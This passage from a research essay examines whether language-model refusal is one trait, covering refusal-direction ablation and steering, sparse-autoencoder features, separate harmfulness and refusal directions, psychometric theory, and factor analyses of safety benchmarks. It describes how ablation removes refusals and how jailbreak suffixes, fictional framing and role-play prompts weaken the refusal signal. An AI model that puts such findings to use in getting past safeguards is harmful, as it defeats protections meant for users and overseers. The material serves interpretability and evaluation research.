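According to the appendix, however, those three figures come from other recipes. Qwen's 87.1% comes from a direction built only from WildGuardMix, one of the four source datasets. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five runs of a recipe that selected short questions the model had refused crisply. On average, directions built by plain rotation flipped only 35.0% in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma.

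In Gemma, the single-category direction from WildGuardMix flipped 1.8% of refusals, while a direction from a hand-selected set of prompts in the same dataset flipped 75.8%. Both directions came from one dataset, so covering more categories can't explain the difference, and the choice of prompts mattered more.

The single-category directions also had little effect on refusals similar to the ones they were derived from. Gemma's direction for hate speech, for example, flipped only 0.6% of the refusals in the safety and content-policy cluster, which includes hate speech. Their failure to affect other kinds of refusal is therefore weak evidence that the kinds are separate.

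The same problem explains an apparent contradiction. The paper's text says that ablating "the safety-derived direction" nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves many other refusals in place. Yet the single-category safety direction flipped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Both can be true only if they refer to different directions. The text probably means the hand-selected WildGuardMix direction, which flipped 96% of Gemma's refusals in the safety and content-policy cluster but only 25% in the other cluster.

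On this reading, the best evidence for several components is what remains after an effective ablation. In the experiment that the text describes, Gemma still refused between 34% and 45% of the requests in the four categories for missing abilities or information, against at most 15% in any of the other categories. (The corresponding figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret, because the prompts were ones that Gemma had refused.)

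Even this leftover may not be evidence of a second refusal mechanism. A text-only model asked to transcribe a recording can't comply, however willing it is, and an honest reply will still look like a refusal. These categories also fall outside what most evaluators mean by refusal propensity, so a scale limited to harmful requests could leave them out.

Ablation can also miss real components. According to the summary by Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Removing a direction that normally matters might therefore change little, because these backups could take over.

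### A shared core and a tail

To explain why different directions have similar effects under steering, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each entry d_j is a feature, and z_j measures how active it is. On any given prompt, z_j is zero for most features. The dictionaries for Gemma have 16,384 features at each layer. For each category of refusal, the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered.

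They report a core of features common to all 11 categories and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few. A language model labelled each feature based on the prompts that activated it most. The core includes features labelled as harmful-content requests and disinformation. The tail includes a feature for transcribing audio or sign language and another for ridicule and harassment. Steering with the average of a category's ten top-ranked features reproduced the rise in refusal and over-refusal, while steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

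A calculation shows how this structure could produce the other results. Let c be a core direction and t₁ and t₂ the tails of two categories, all of length one and perpendicular to one another. If the category directions are c + t₁ and c + t₂, their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the typical range. Suppose the model refuses when the core component exceeds 1. Steering along either category direction raises the core component by the same amount, so both increase refusal, while the tails affect the wording.

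Ablation depends more on which category's direction is used. If a prompt from the second category has activation 4c + 4t₂, ablating that category's own direction removes all of it. Ablating the first category's direction leaves 2c − 2t₁ + 4t₂, so half of the core remains and the model still refuses. Categories can therefore share features even when steering generalises across them and ablation does not. The calculation also predicts that ablating a category's own direction will remove refusals in that category. This did not happen in Gemma, so the calculation can't be the whole explanation.

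The size of the core is also uncertain. For each category, the researchers listed the top 1,000 features at three layers, and they report that between 878 and 893 appear in all 11 lists. That is impossible given their other figures, because a feature in all 11 lists must be in both lists of any pair, and some pairs share only 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer. These overlaps are still far above the roughly 60 features that random lists would share. But the researchers found that steering worked best with about ten features and that lower-ranked ones added noise, so many of the shared features may have little to do with refusal.

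### Components with different roles

The work on cones and categories found several directions but did not establish what role each plays. Two other studies suggest roles. To study what safety training changes, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks that had often worked on it. They fitted a linear map from its activations before training to its activations afterwards, then used singular value decomposition to split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the change each explains.

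In the later layers, one dominant direction predicted refusals about as well as a conventional refusal direction did. Smaller directions responded to particular features of the prompts: one to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", which jailbreaks use to present a harmful request as a story, and another to the fragments of the name "ChatGPT" in a role-play prompt. In one example prompt, the strongest direction at layer 14 contributed 0.52 to the dominant direction at layer 25, on a measure that traces a later value back to its sources. The direction for fictional framing contributed −0.11, so it weakened the dominant direction.

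This method is designed to capture only what the extra training changed. The model may already have been able to recognise toxic text, for example, in which case the method would not show that ability. The results cover one model and one kind of training, but they suggest that small directions detect features of a prompt and strengthen or weaken a larger one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, make a simpler division, between recognising harm and refusing. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the chat template that follows it. Omitting the template tokens after the instruction lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%, which suggests that part of the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

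The models' mistakes helped to separate harmfulness from refusal. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful prompt, its activations at the end of the instruction were close to those for other harmful prompts, but at the end of the template they were close to those for harmless prompts it had accepted. Harmless prompts that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations at the end of the instruction therefore seem to encode mainly whether a request is harmful, and those at the end of the template mainly whether the model will refuse it.

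Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from these positions. The two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either could make a model refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. To tell their effects apart, they asked the model after each instruction whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

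If a direction makes a harmless request seem harmful, steering along it should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas a direction that only promotes refusal should leave the answer at "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer, and steering along the refusal direction generally did not. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The two directions clearly have different effects. The test is limited, however, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might favour that word without representing whether the request is harmful.

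Some jailbreak suffixes and templates reduced the refusal signal while the activations still indicated harm, whereas persuasive rewordings sometimes made the request register as harmless. A model might therefore comply with a dangerous request because it fails to detect the danger, or it might detect the danger and comply anyway. The general level s_m in the previous section's derivation would then combine sensitivity to harm with readiness to refuse.

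Zhao and colleagues also report that refusal directions are very similar across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more. Much of the apparent conflict with the 11 distinct directions reported by Joad and colleagues comes from the choice of categories. Zhao and colleagues compared only kinds of harmful request, and Gemma's directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics also had similarities above 0.8. The results on over-refusal are harder to reconcile. In one study, wrongly refused prompts resemble other refused prompts at the end of the template, but in the other, the contrast between refused and answered benign prompts is nearly perpendicular to the usual refusal direction. The studies used different models and measures, so neither result refutes the other.

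All of these studies measured activations around the point where the prompt ends and the reply begins. That may be too early for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model could recognise harm in the prompt but decide whether to refuse only while it reasons. A direction found at the end of the prompt might then reflect an early inclination rather than the final decision.

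### Several inputs, one decision

Defenders of the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that the components are inputs to a single decision variable. Suppose a model adds the projections of its activation onto two perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and refuses when the sum exceeds 4. A harmful prompt with activation (3, 3) has a sum of 6, so the model refuses. Ablating either direction lowers the sum to 3, and the model answers. A harmless prompt with activation (1, 1) has a sum of 2, and adding 3 units along either direction raises it to 5, so the model refuses.

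The same is true of every direction between the two. Ablating (0.6, 0.8) lowers the harmful prompt's sum to 0.12, and adding 3 units of it raises the harmless prompt's sum to 6.2. The model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions even though whether it refuses depends on one number. The example also shows the benefit of ablating several directions together. For a more extreme prompt at (5, 5), ablating only one of the original two directions leaves a sum of 5, so the model still refuses, while ablating both leaves 0.

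The studies offer some support for this reply. Pan and colleagues found that the smaller directions promote or suppress the dominant one. Zhao and colleagues speculate that models reason about refusal from the harmfulness signal, which would make harmfulness a cause of refusal rather than a separate component of it. The similar trade-offs under steering also make sense if all the directions affect the same variable. A direct test would hold the projection onto the dominant direction fixed while changing the inputs. The reply would be right if refusal then stayed constant, but if refusal still changed, at least one component would be affecting the output without going through the dominant direction.

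The reply can also be trivially true, because at any point a model has a single probability of refusing, however many mechanisms produce it. The reply is informative about those mechanisms only if the decision variable is an identifiable quantity inside the model that different kinds of refusal depend on before the output. The evidence for such a quantity is reasonably good for harmful requests, but weak for over-refusal and for requests that a model is unable to fulfil.

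## The case that internal and behavioural dimensions are separate questions

Even if further research removed these doubts and showed that every chat model has exactly one internal quantity on which all its refusals depend, evaluators could not conclude that one number per model describes how models differ. A short formal argument shows that the number of refusal directions inside each model and the number of traits needed to compare models do not determine each other.

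### One mediator in every model

Let z_mj be the projection of prompt j onto model m's refusal direction, and let the log-odds of refusal depend on the prompt only through this projection:

log-odds of refusal = k_m(z_mj − c_m)

The threshold c_m is the projection at which the model has an even chance of refusing. The slope k_m determines how quickly refusal becomes more likely as the projection rises. (This slope belongs to the model, unlike the k_j of the earlier derivation, which belonged to the prompt.)

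In the equation, each model has exactly one mediator, and pushing the projection far enough up or down makes the model refuse everything or nothing. This is all that defenders of a single scale claim about individual models. Whether one number per model is enough depends on which terms vary across models.

In the simplest pool, only the thresholds vary. Every prompt has the same projection z_j in every model, and all models share one slope k. The log-odds are then

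k(z_j − c_m) = θ_m − b_j, with θ_m = −k c_m and b_j = −k z_j

This is the Rasch model, which is the 2PL model with every discrimination set to 1. One trait accounts for all the differences between language models, and a language model with a lower threshold is more likely to refuse each prompt. The earlier derivation of a refusal scale assumed much the same kind of pool, because raising a language model's general level has the same effect as lowering its threshold.

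### Models with different slopes

Now let the slopes vary as well. Take four prompts with projections −1, 0, 1 and 2, from the mildest to the most harmful, and three models (not those of the earlier invented table). The equation gives these probabilities of refusal:

| Model | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (k = 1, c = 0) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| B (k = 1, c = 1) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
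| C (k = 3, c = 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Model A refuses every prompt more readily than model B does. Compared with model C, it refuses the two mildest prompts more readily and the two most harmful ones less readily. The prompts rank in the same order for all three models, but the models' order of strictness depends on the prompt.

The ranking therefore depends on which prompts evaluators include in the benchmark. With only the two harmful prompts, C is the strictest model, with an average refusal rate of 90%, against 81% for A and 62% for B. With only the two mild ones, C is the most lenient, at 10%, against 38% for A and 19% for B. With all four prompts, the rates are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so C ranks in the middle despite having the most extreme rate on both kinds of prompt.

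Letting discrimination vary across prompts, as the 2PL model does, doesn't solve this. The log-odds for A exceed those for B by exactly 1 on every prompt. In the 2PL model, that gap equals a_j(θ_A − θ_B), so every prompt must have the same discrimination. The gap between C and A would then also have to be constant, but it ranges from −3.5 on the mildest prompt to 2.5 on the most harmful one.

The log-odds equal k_m z_j − k_m c_m, so they depend on two numbers for each model, its slope k_m and the product k_m c_m. If these two numbers vary separately across a pool of models, describing the pool takes two dimensions.

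One dimension is enough if the two numbers are linearly related across models. For example, if every model has a threshold of 0.5, the log-odds are k_m(z_j − 0.5), and the slope alone describes each model. But a model with a higher slope refuses more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the mild ones, so the single trait measures how sharply a model distinguishes prompts, not how strongly it tends to refuse.

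### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how observers tell a signal from noise, assigns each observer two numbers, sensitivity and criterion. For a radiologist who looks for tumours on scans, sensitivity is how well she can tell scans with a tumour from scans without one, and the criterion is how much evidence she needs before she reports a tumour. Two radiologists who differ in both may report the same number of tumours, so the number of reports alone doesn't reveal either quantity.

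Suppose a model refuses when z_j plus random noise exceeds c_m, where the noise follows a logistic distribution with spread 1/k_m. This gives the equation above. The threshold c_m is the criterion, and the slope k_m is the sensitivity, since a higher k_m means less noise and so a more reliable separation of harmful prompts from mild ones.

If the two prompts with projections of 0 or less are benign, their refusal rates measure over-refusal. A and B have the same sensitivity, but A refuses both harmful and benign prompts 19 percentage points more often than B. C has higher sensitivity, so it refuses more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the benign ones than either A or B. Evaluators who want to know whether a model is safe and useful need to distinguish differences in sensitivity from differences in how readily models refuse overall, and a single refusal score mixes the two.

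Steering changes only the criterion in this equation, because adding α to every projection has the same effect as lowering c_m by α. Steering B by 1 therefore makes it behave exactly like A, but no amount of steering makes it behave like C. This would explain why refusals of harmful and benign prompts rise together under steering, and why steered copies of one model could fit a single scale even if a pool of separately trained models did not.

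The distinction between sensitivity and criterion resembles the one Zhao and colleagues drew between recognising harm and refusing. The two distinctions need not match, because sensitivity and criterion describe how refusal depends on one projection, while Zhao and colleagues measured two directions. A model that represented harm poorly might have low sensitivity, meaning a low slope, but a noisy link between recognising harm and refusing would also lower it.

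### Models that order prompts differently

So far, we have assumed that each prompt has the same projection in every model. This assumption can be relaxed somewhat. If one model's projections were all twice as large as another's, or all shifted by 3, a different slope and threshold would compensate. They can't compensate for a difference in the pattern of projections, as in the earlier example where the request for song lyrics added 5 to the projection in one model and 0 in the others.

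Developers could set their models' strictness separately for weapons, copyright and medical advice. Suppose a prompt's projection onto the refusal direction is the model's strictness level for that topic plus an amount specific to the prompt. Each model would still have a single mediator, because the topic levels affect refusal only through the projection. But predicting a model's responses across the topics would require three numbers for that model, one per topic, and could require thirty if there were thirty topics.

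The projections can be arranged in a table with one row per model and one column per prompt. Interpretability studies can show that the numbers in each row are positions along one line within that model. The number of traits depends on how the rows relate to one another, and having one line in each model does not limit how they relate.

Disagreements between language models about which prompts to refuse require a second trait only when one number per model cannot account for them. Suppose one prompt has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0, and another has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty −1. The log-odds of refusal are 2 and 1 for a language model with trait 1, and −2 and 0 for one with trait −1. The two language models order the prompts differently, but both fit the 2PL model perfectly.

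### Differences within and between people

Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the parallel gap in psychology by imagining Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries out some rules in working memory, remembers Fibonacci and writes down 13. Perception, memory and insight help explain how he reached the answer, but general intelligence does not, because that concept explains differences between people.

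Their argument rests on the standard measurement model, which gives each person one fixed position on the trait. A fixed position cannot explain why one person's answers vary. The model supports only comparisons between people, in which researchers would expect a different person with a lower position to score lower.

Borsboom and colleagues accept causal claims about an individual's height because changes within one person and differences between people have the same effect, but they see no such evidence for intelligence. Einstein in platform shoes, for example, can reach the same shelf as a taller person, so the two are interchangeable for that purpose. Steering lets researchers test whether refusal is like height in this respect. In the worked example, a push of 1 makes B interchangeable with A, but no push makes B interchangeable with C.

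Borsboom and colleagues call a construct locally homogeneous when the same dimension applies within and between individuals, and suggest that mood and arousal might qualify. A locally heterogeneous construct may have a clear structure across a population even though its structure differs from one individual to another. Refusal propensity would be locally homogeneous if models differed only in their thresholds, and locally heterogeneous if, for example, some models refused through one mechanism and others through several, while one scale still described them all.

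According to Borsboom's comment on Weinberger (2015), Weinberger rejects a causal reading that applies only between individuals, claiming that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each subject. Borsboom credits him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, evaluators who want to call refusal propensity a cause of models' responses need to find something inside each model that plays this role. Internal evidence would then be more relevant to what the trait is, but describing a pool of models would not take fewer traits.

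### Why ergodicity is too strong a requirement

The psychologist Peter Molenaar gave the gap a mathematical form in a 2004 manifesto, borrowing the concept of ergodicity from physics. In an ergodic process, the statistics of many individuals at one moment match those of one individual over time, so researchers can generalise from either to the other. For normally distributed processes, Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions:

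- The process must be stationary, with no trends or cycles over time.
- It must be homogeneous, so that every individual follows exactly the same model. In factor analysis, this means the same number of factors and the same loadings, which are the weights that link each factor to the measured variables.

Molenaar concludes that if either condition fails, no lawful relation connects the two kinds of result. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, note that the problem also affects the dimensionality of latent variable models. A one-factor result within individuals therefore does not imply one between them.

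The theorems concern variation over time, so they apply to variation across prompts only by analogy. Stationarity is easier for a language model to meet than homogeneity, because the model's weights stay fixed and each new conversation starts afresh. Differences in slope or in the pattern of projections violate homogeneity. Differences in threshold alone also violate it, because *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) requires every individual to have the same mean.

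A refusal scale does not need full ergodicity, under which all models would refuse to the same degree and there would be nothing to rank. The useful condition is measurement invariance, which requires items to relate to the trait in the same way for every individual but lets individuals differ in their level of it. Adolf and colleagues show that when measurement invariance holds over time and across subjects, the two levels of analysis share a form of structure even without full ergodicity. A pool of models that differ only in their thresholds is an example, since the same equation links prompts to refusal in every model.

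Without such a condition, two behaviours can be positively related at one level and negatively related at the other. In Borsboom and Haslbeck's typing example, people make more errors when forced to type faster, but faster typists generally make fewer errors because skilled typists are both fast and accurate.

In an example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a drink reduces each person's anxiety by the same amount, but the people who drink more on a given evening are more anxious than the others. This can happen because people differ in how much they drink and how anxious they are on average.

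Refusal and over-refusal could show the same reversal. Steering any one of the three models raises both. Across a pool of models, they would rise together if the models differed mainly in their criterion, as A and B do. If the models differed mainly in sensitivity, those that refused more harmful prompts would refuse fewer benign ones. A single direction controls both behaviours within each model, but that isn't enough to tell whether they correlate positively or negatively across models.

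Internal evidence can still help explain differences between models. Borsboom and Haslbeck argue that a formal theory can connect the levels even when a direct statistical inference can't, because researchers can work out what the theory predicts at each one. They point out that evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from comparing people with one another. The equation for refusal is a small theory of this kind. It predicts what steering does to one model, and it also predicts results for a pool of models once someone specifies how the projections, slopes and thresholds vary across them.

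### Several mechanisms behind one scale

The reverse gap also exists. Suppose each model has two unconnected mechanisms, one for dangerous requests and one for copyright, so ablating either leaves the other intact. Their strengths in model m are u_m and v_m, and the log-odds of refusal are u_m − b_j for a dangerous prompt and v_m − b_j for a copyright prompt.

Now suppose v_m = 2u_m in every model, perhaps because developers who invest more in safety training strengthen both mechanisms. The log-odds for a copyright prompt become 2(u_m − b_j/2). This is the 2PL model with trait u_m, discrimination 2 and difficulty b_j/2, so one trait fits both kinds of prompt perfectly.

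The two mechanisms can look like one even if they are not perfectly correlated. In the earlier example of drugs and copyright, responses correlated at 0.6 within a topic and 0.3 between topics. If each topic has its own mechanism and all prompts measure their mechanism equally well, the correlation between topics is 0.6 times the correlation between the mechanisms, so the mechanisms in that example correlate at 0.5. If they instead correlated at 0.95, the correlation between topics would be 0.57, only 0.03 below the correlation within a topic. In a pool of 192 models, the sampling error of a single correlation of this size is about 0.05, which is larger than that difference. An analysis that combined many prompts might still detect the second mechanism, but the second mechanism would have little practical effect on the ranking.

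Psychometricians do not treat unidimensionality as evidence of a single process. Isaac Bejar pointed out in 1983 that a one-dimensional test can measure more than one psychological process. In *Rasch Q&A*, Linacre compares this to heat, which is one dimension for most purposes, although transmission by radiation, conduction and convection are different dimensions in some situations.

The mechanisms can even differ between individuals. Borsboom et al. describe simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which one person's responses followed a one-factor model, another's a two-factor model, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone at a single point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even if most of the individuals had a different structure. Similarly, if a one-factor model fitted data pooled from many language models, that would not show that each has one refusal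 direction.

Joad and colleagues found distinct refusal directions in three models. This would be evidence against a single scale only if the strengths of the corresponding mechanisms varied separately across models, and three models are too few to tell whether they do. But a scale that relies on correlated mechanisms depends on which models are measured. If a new developer trained its models heavily to refuse requests involving copyright and hardly at all to refuse those involving weapons, the correlation would weaken, and a scale that had worked well could stop working without any change in the older models.

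### How separate processes can come to look like one trait

In the copyright example, the developer's investment causes both strengths, so the single trait corresponds to something outside the model. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues show that a single trait can appear even without a common cause. Scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, g. They instead propose mutualism, in which separate cognitive processes help one another develop. For example, better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and those strategies make memory more efficient.

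Each process x_i grows according to the equation

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i(1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i/K_i

where the sum runs over all the other processes. The first term describes growth that levels off at K_i, the limit set by that process's own resources. The second adds the help from the other processes, with M_ij as the strength of the help that process i receives from process j. The growth rate a_i affects how fast a process develops but not where it ends up.

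In their main simulation, each of 1,000 artificial people had 16 processes. The resources K_i were random and uncorrelated, so nobody had a general advantage built in. Every M_ij was 0.05 and was the same for everyone. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + 0.05 × (the sum of the other 15 processes)

Solving these equations for all 16 processes gives x_i = (K_i + 0.2 ΣK)/1.05, where ΣK is the sum of the person's 16 resources. Because this sum contributes to every process, any two processes correlate at about 0.51. The simulated correlations were close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the data well.

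The sum of resources behaves statistically like g, but it is not a separate quantity that affects all the processes. One person may score highly because of exceptional memory resources, another because of exceptional language resources and a third because none of their resources is low. Van der Maas and colleagues also note that this version of mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariances, so researchers could not determine which is correct by collecting more test scores of the same kind.

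Changing only the interactions between the 16 processes changed the number of factors. With no interactions, the processes produced no common factor. When the researchers divided them into four groups and set M_ij to 0.08 within groups and 0.02 between groups, fitting the data took four correlated factors. The number of processes inside each person therefore did not determine the number of dimensions along which people differed.

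It is unknown whether refusal mechanisms strengthen one another during training. A model that recognises harm more accurately might learn more from examples of refusal, but training on one kind of refusal might also leave the others unchanged. The mutualism model shows that a single behavioural factor for refusal could emerge without a common cause, though such a factor could also reflect a single mediator.

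### Would similar training data close the gap?

Defenders of a single scale can reply that models could have different patterns of projections but probably don't. Language models learn from much of the same public text, and some developers train on the same safety datasets or on the outputs of other developers' models. People also broadly agree that bomb instructions are more dangerous than song lyrics. So different models may well place prompts in roughly the same order.

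This hypothesis is reasonable, and it supplies the premise missing from the argument from a single direction. But it is a claim about similarity between models, so showing that each model has a refusal direction does not support it. To test it, researchers would have to compare how the same prompts project onto the refusal directions of many models. They might find close agreement on weapons and much less on copyright, medical advice or sexual content, where developers' policies leave more room for choice.

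If models trained on similar data differed only in how strict they were overall, one scale would fit their responses whether each model had one refusal mechanism or ten. A single mediator still helps, because it limits how models can differ. If all models have one mediator and the same pattern of projections, they can differ only in slope and threshold, so evaluators need at most two numbers per model. If each model had ten mechanisms, similar projections along one direction would not provide that limit.

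Models that agree completely on the order of prompts can still rank differently depending on which prompts are used. This happens with A, B and C because C has a steeper slope. Similar training data gives less reason to expect equal slopes than to expect agreement on the order, since a larger or more capable model might distinguish harmful requests from harmless lookalikes better than a small one trained on the same examples.

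A refusal scale can be useful in practice without a perfect fit. The curves for A and C cross at a projection of 0.75, and those for B and C cross at 0.25. If every prompt in a benchmark is above 0.75, C is always stricter than A, and A is stricter than B. A refusal scale for clearly harmful requests could therefore rank models consistently even if their slopes differ. The ranking would not carry over to borderline or benign requests, where over-refusal occurs.

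## Do refusal responses across many models fit one dimension?

Finding out whether one number can describe how models differ in refusal requires analysing responses from many models, as three 2026 studies did. Together, they suggest that no single trait accounts for everything safety benchmarks record, but that responses to requests for dangerous or illegal help come fairly close to fitting one dimension.

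### Predicting hidden responses on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues used HELM Safety's public scores for each model on each prompt to examine whether the suite measures what they call harmful refusal, a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests. Four of the suite's five benchmarks might measure it, but on three of those, almost all of the 81 models passed almost every prompt, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The models differed too little on these three to tell how many dimensions they differ along. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

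The analysis covered 398 HarmBench prompts. Of these, 199 were standard prompts (direct requests for something harmful), 99 were contextual prompts (such requests placed in a longer scenario), and 100 were copyright prompts (requests for protected text). Two language models scored each reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top mark.

They then hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted several IRT models to the rest and checked how well each one predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the actual response. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. A forecast that gave every prompt a 67% chance of a pass would score about 0.63.

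A single trait does not appear to explain the responses, because the 2PL model predicted them much better when each language model had separate traits for standard, contextual and copyright prompts. Log-loss fell from 0.470 with one trait to 0.258 with three, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the response that occurred rose from about 63% to 77%.

Most of that improvement comes from a poor baseline. Stewart and colleagues also fitted the Rasch model and the 3PL model, which extends the 2PL model by giving each prompt a minimum probability of a pass, however low the trait. These are the log-losses:

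| | Rasch | 2PL | 3PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 0.330 | 0.470 | 0.322 |
| Three traits | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.261 |

With one trait, the Rasch model predicted far better than the 2PL model. The Rasch model is the 2PL model with equal discriminations, so the best 2PL fit must match the training responses at least as well as the best Rasch fit. But the published 2PL fit was worse. The published AIC scores, which combine fit to the training responses with a penalty for each parameter, correspond to a log-loss on those responses of about 0.47 for the 2PL model and 0.31 for the Rasch model. The fitting procedure evidently missed the best one-trait 2PL model, so 0.470 exaggerates how much worse predictions are with one trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to their own HarmBench data, and there the 2PL model had the better AIC.

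A fairer comparison is 0.330 against 0.263 within the Rasch model, or 0.322 for the best one-trait model against 0.258. Either way, the typical probability rises from about 72% to 77%, a much smaller but consistent improvement. The researchers repeated the test with five random splits of the data and fitted each model 20 times per split. In every split, the worst three-trait 2PL fit beat the best one-trait 3PL fit.

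The results don't establish that three is the right number of traits. Seven traits, one for each of HarmBench's harm domains, gave a log-loss of 0.255, which is hardly better. Models with two to ten unnamed traits all scored about 0.28. The hidden responses also came from the same language models and prompts as the training data, so the test doesn't show whether the three traits would help describe new language models.

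### Copyright and the remaining prompts

Of the three traits, those for standard and contextual prompts are the most closely related, with a correlation of 0.785. The copyright trait correlates at 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual one. Most correlations between domains other than copyright are between 0.65 and 0.85. Model D in the first section's invented table, which refused only the song lyrics, is an extreme example of how copyright refusals can differ from other refusals.

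Stewart and colleagues therefore removed the copyright prompts and repeated the test on the rest. One trait gave a log-loss of 0.293, and separate traits for standard and contextual prompts gave 0.278. The second trait helped in all five splits, but it raised the typical probability by only about one percentage point. (The one-trait 2PL model seems to have fitted properly this time.)

Most of the departure from one dimension on HarmBench thus involves copyright, where a pass may reflect what a model has memorised as well as whether it refuses. The small remaining difference is harder to interpret because contextual prompts are longer and supply background material, so the second trait could reflect how well a model handles long prompts rather than a separate kind of refusal. Stewart and colleagues likewise say that the result doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

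### Comparing models from different developers

If one trait explains the responses, models with the same level of that trait should be equally likely to pass a given prompt, whoever developed them. When they are not, the prompt shows differential item functioning (DIF). Stewart and colleagues looked for DIF by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models.

The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait and compared developers' odds of passing each prompt within each band. If 8 of 10 OpenAI models in a band pass a prompt (odds of 4 to 1) and 2 of 4 Anthropic models pass it (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio is 4. They combined these ratios across the bands with the Mantel-Haenszel method. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 tables with no developer differences, and flagged a prompt only if its combined ratio was more extreme than the most extreme ratio in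 95% of those tables.

Matching models on a single trait flagged 13 of the 398 prompts, while matching them separately on the trait for each type of prompt flagged only one.

A single score can produce such flags. Suppose a benchmark has 300 ordinary harmful prompts and 100 copyright prompts. Company X's models refuse 90% of the ordinary prompts and 50% of the copyright ones, while company Y's models refuse 80% of each. Both refuse 320 prompts, so an analyst who matches them on the total will find that Y's models are too strict on copyright prompts and X's are too strict on the others. If the analyst scores the two types separately, the companies differ on two traits, and no individual prompt has to be flagged.

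The fall from 13 flags to one overstates how well the separate traits work, because the cutoff was strict. Under a looser cutoff, set separately for each prompt, the count fell from 94 to 50. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some developer differences probably remain within each type. The method can also hide differences. If a developer's models are stricter on every copyright prompt, their estimated copyright trait rises to account for the difference.

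### Three factors from eight benchmarks

HarmBench is only one set of prompts. To compare benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the 2PL model separately to each of their eight benchmarks, so each language model had eight trait estimates. They then used factor analysis to see whether a smaller number of factors could explain the correlations between those estimates. This analysis included the 134 of their 192 language models that had a valid score for every prompt.

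One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution had a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of 0.32, and analysts usually want a value below 0.06. RMSEA measures the mismatch between the observed correlations and those the factors imply. The three-factor solution passed another common test of fit, the comparative fit index, but no solution reached a close fit on RMSEA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore conclude firmly that there are at least two dimensions and treat the third as tentative.

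The table shows how the benchmarks fall into three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How replies are scored | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal of harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusal of harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
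| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal of harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusal of harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

One factor could fit the suite poorly even if refusal were one-dimensional, because the suite includes TruthfulQA, which was never meant to measure refusal. The refusal strictness factor is better evidence. Models' traits on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, although the two benchmarks use different prompts and judges. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.67 to −0.77. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering benign requests, so models that refuse harmful requests more often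 also tend to refuse benign ones more often. In the previous section's terms, these models seem to differ mainly in criterion rather than sensitivity.

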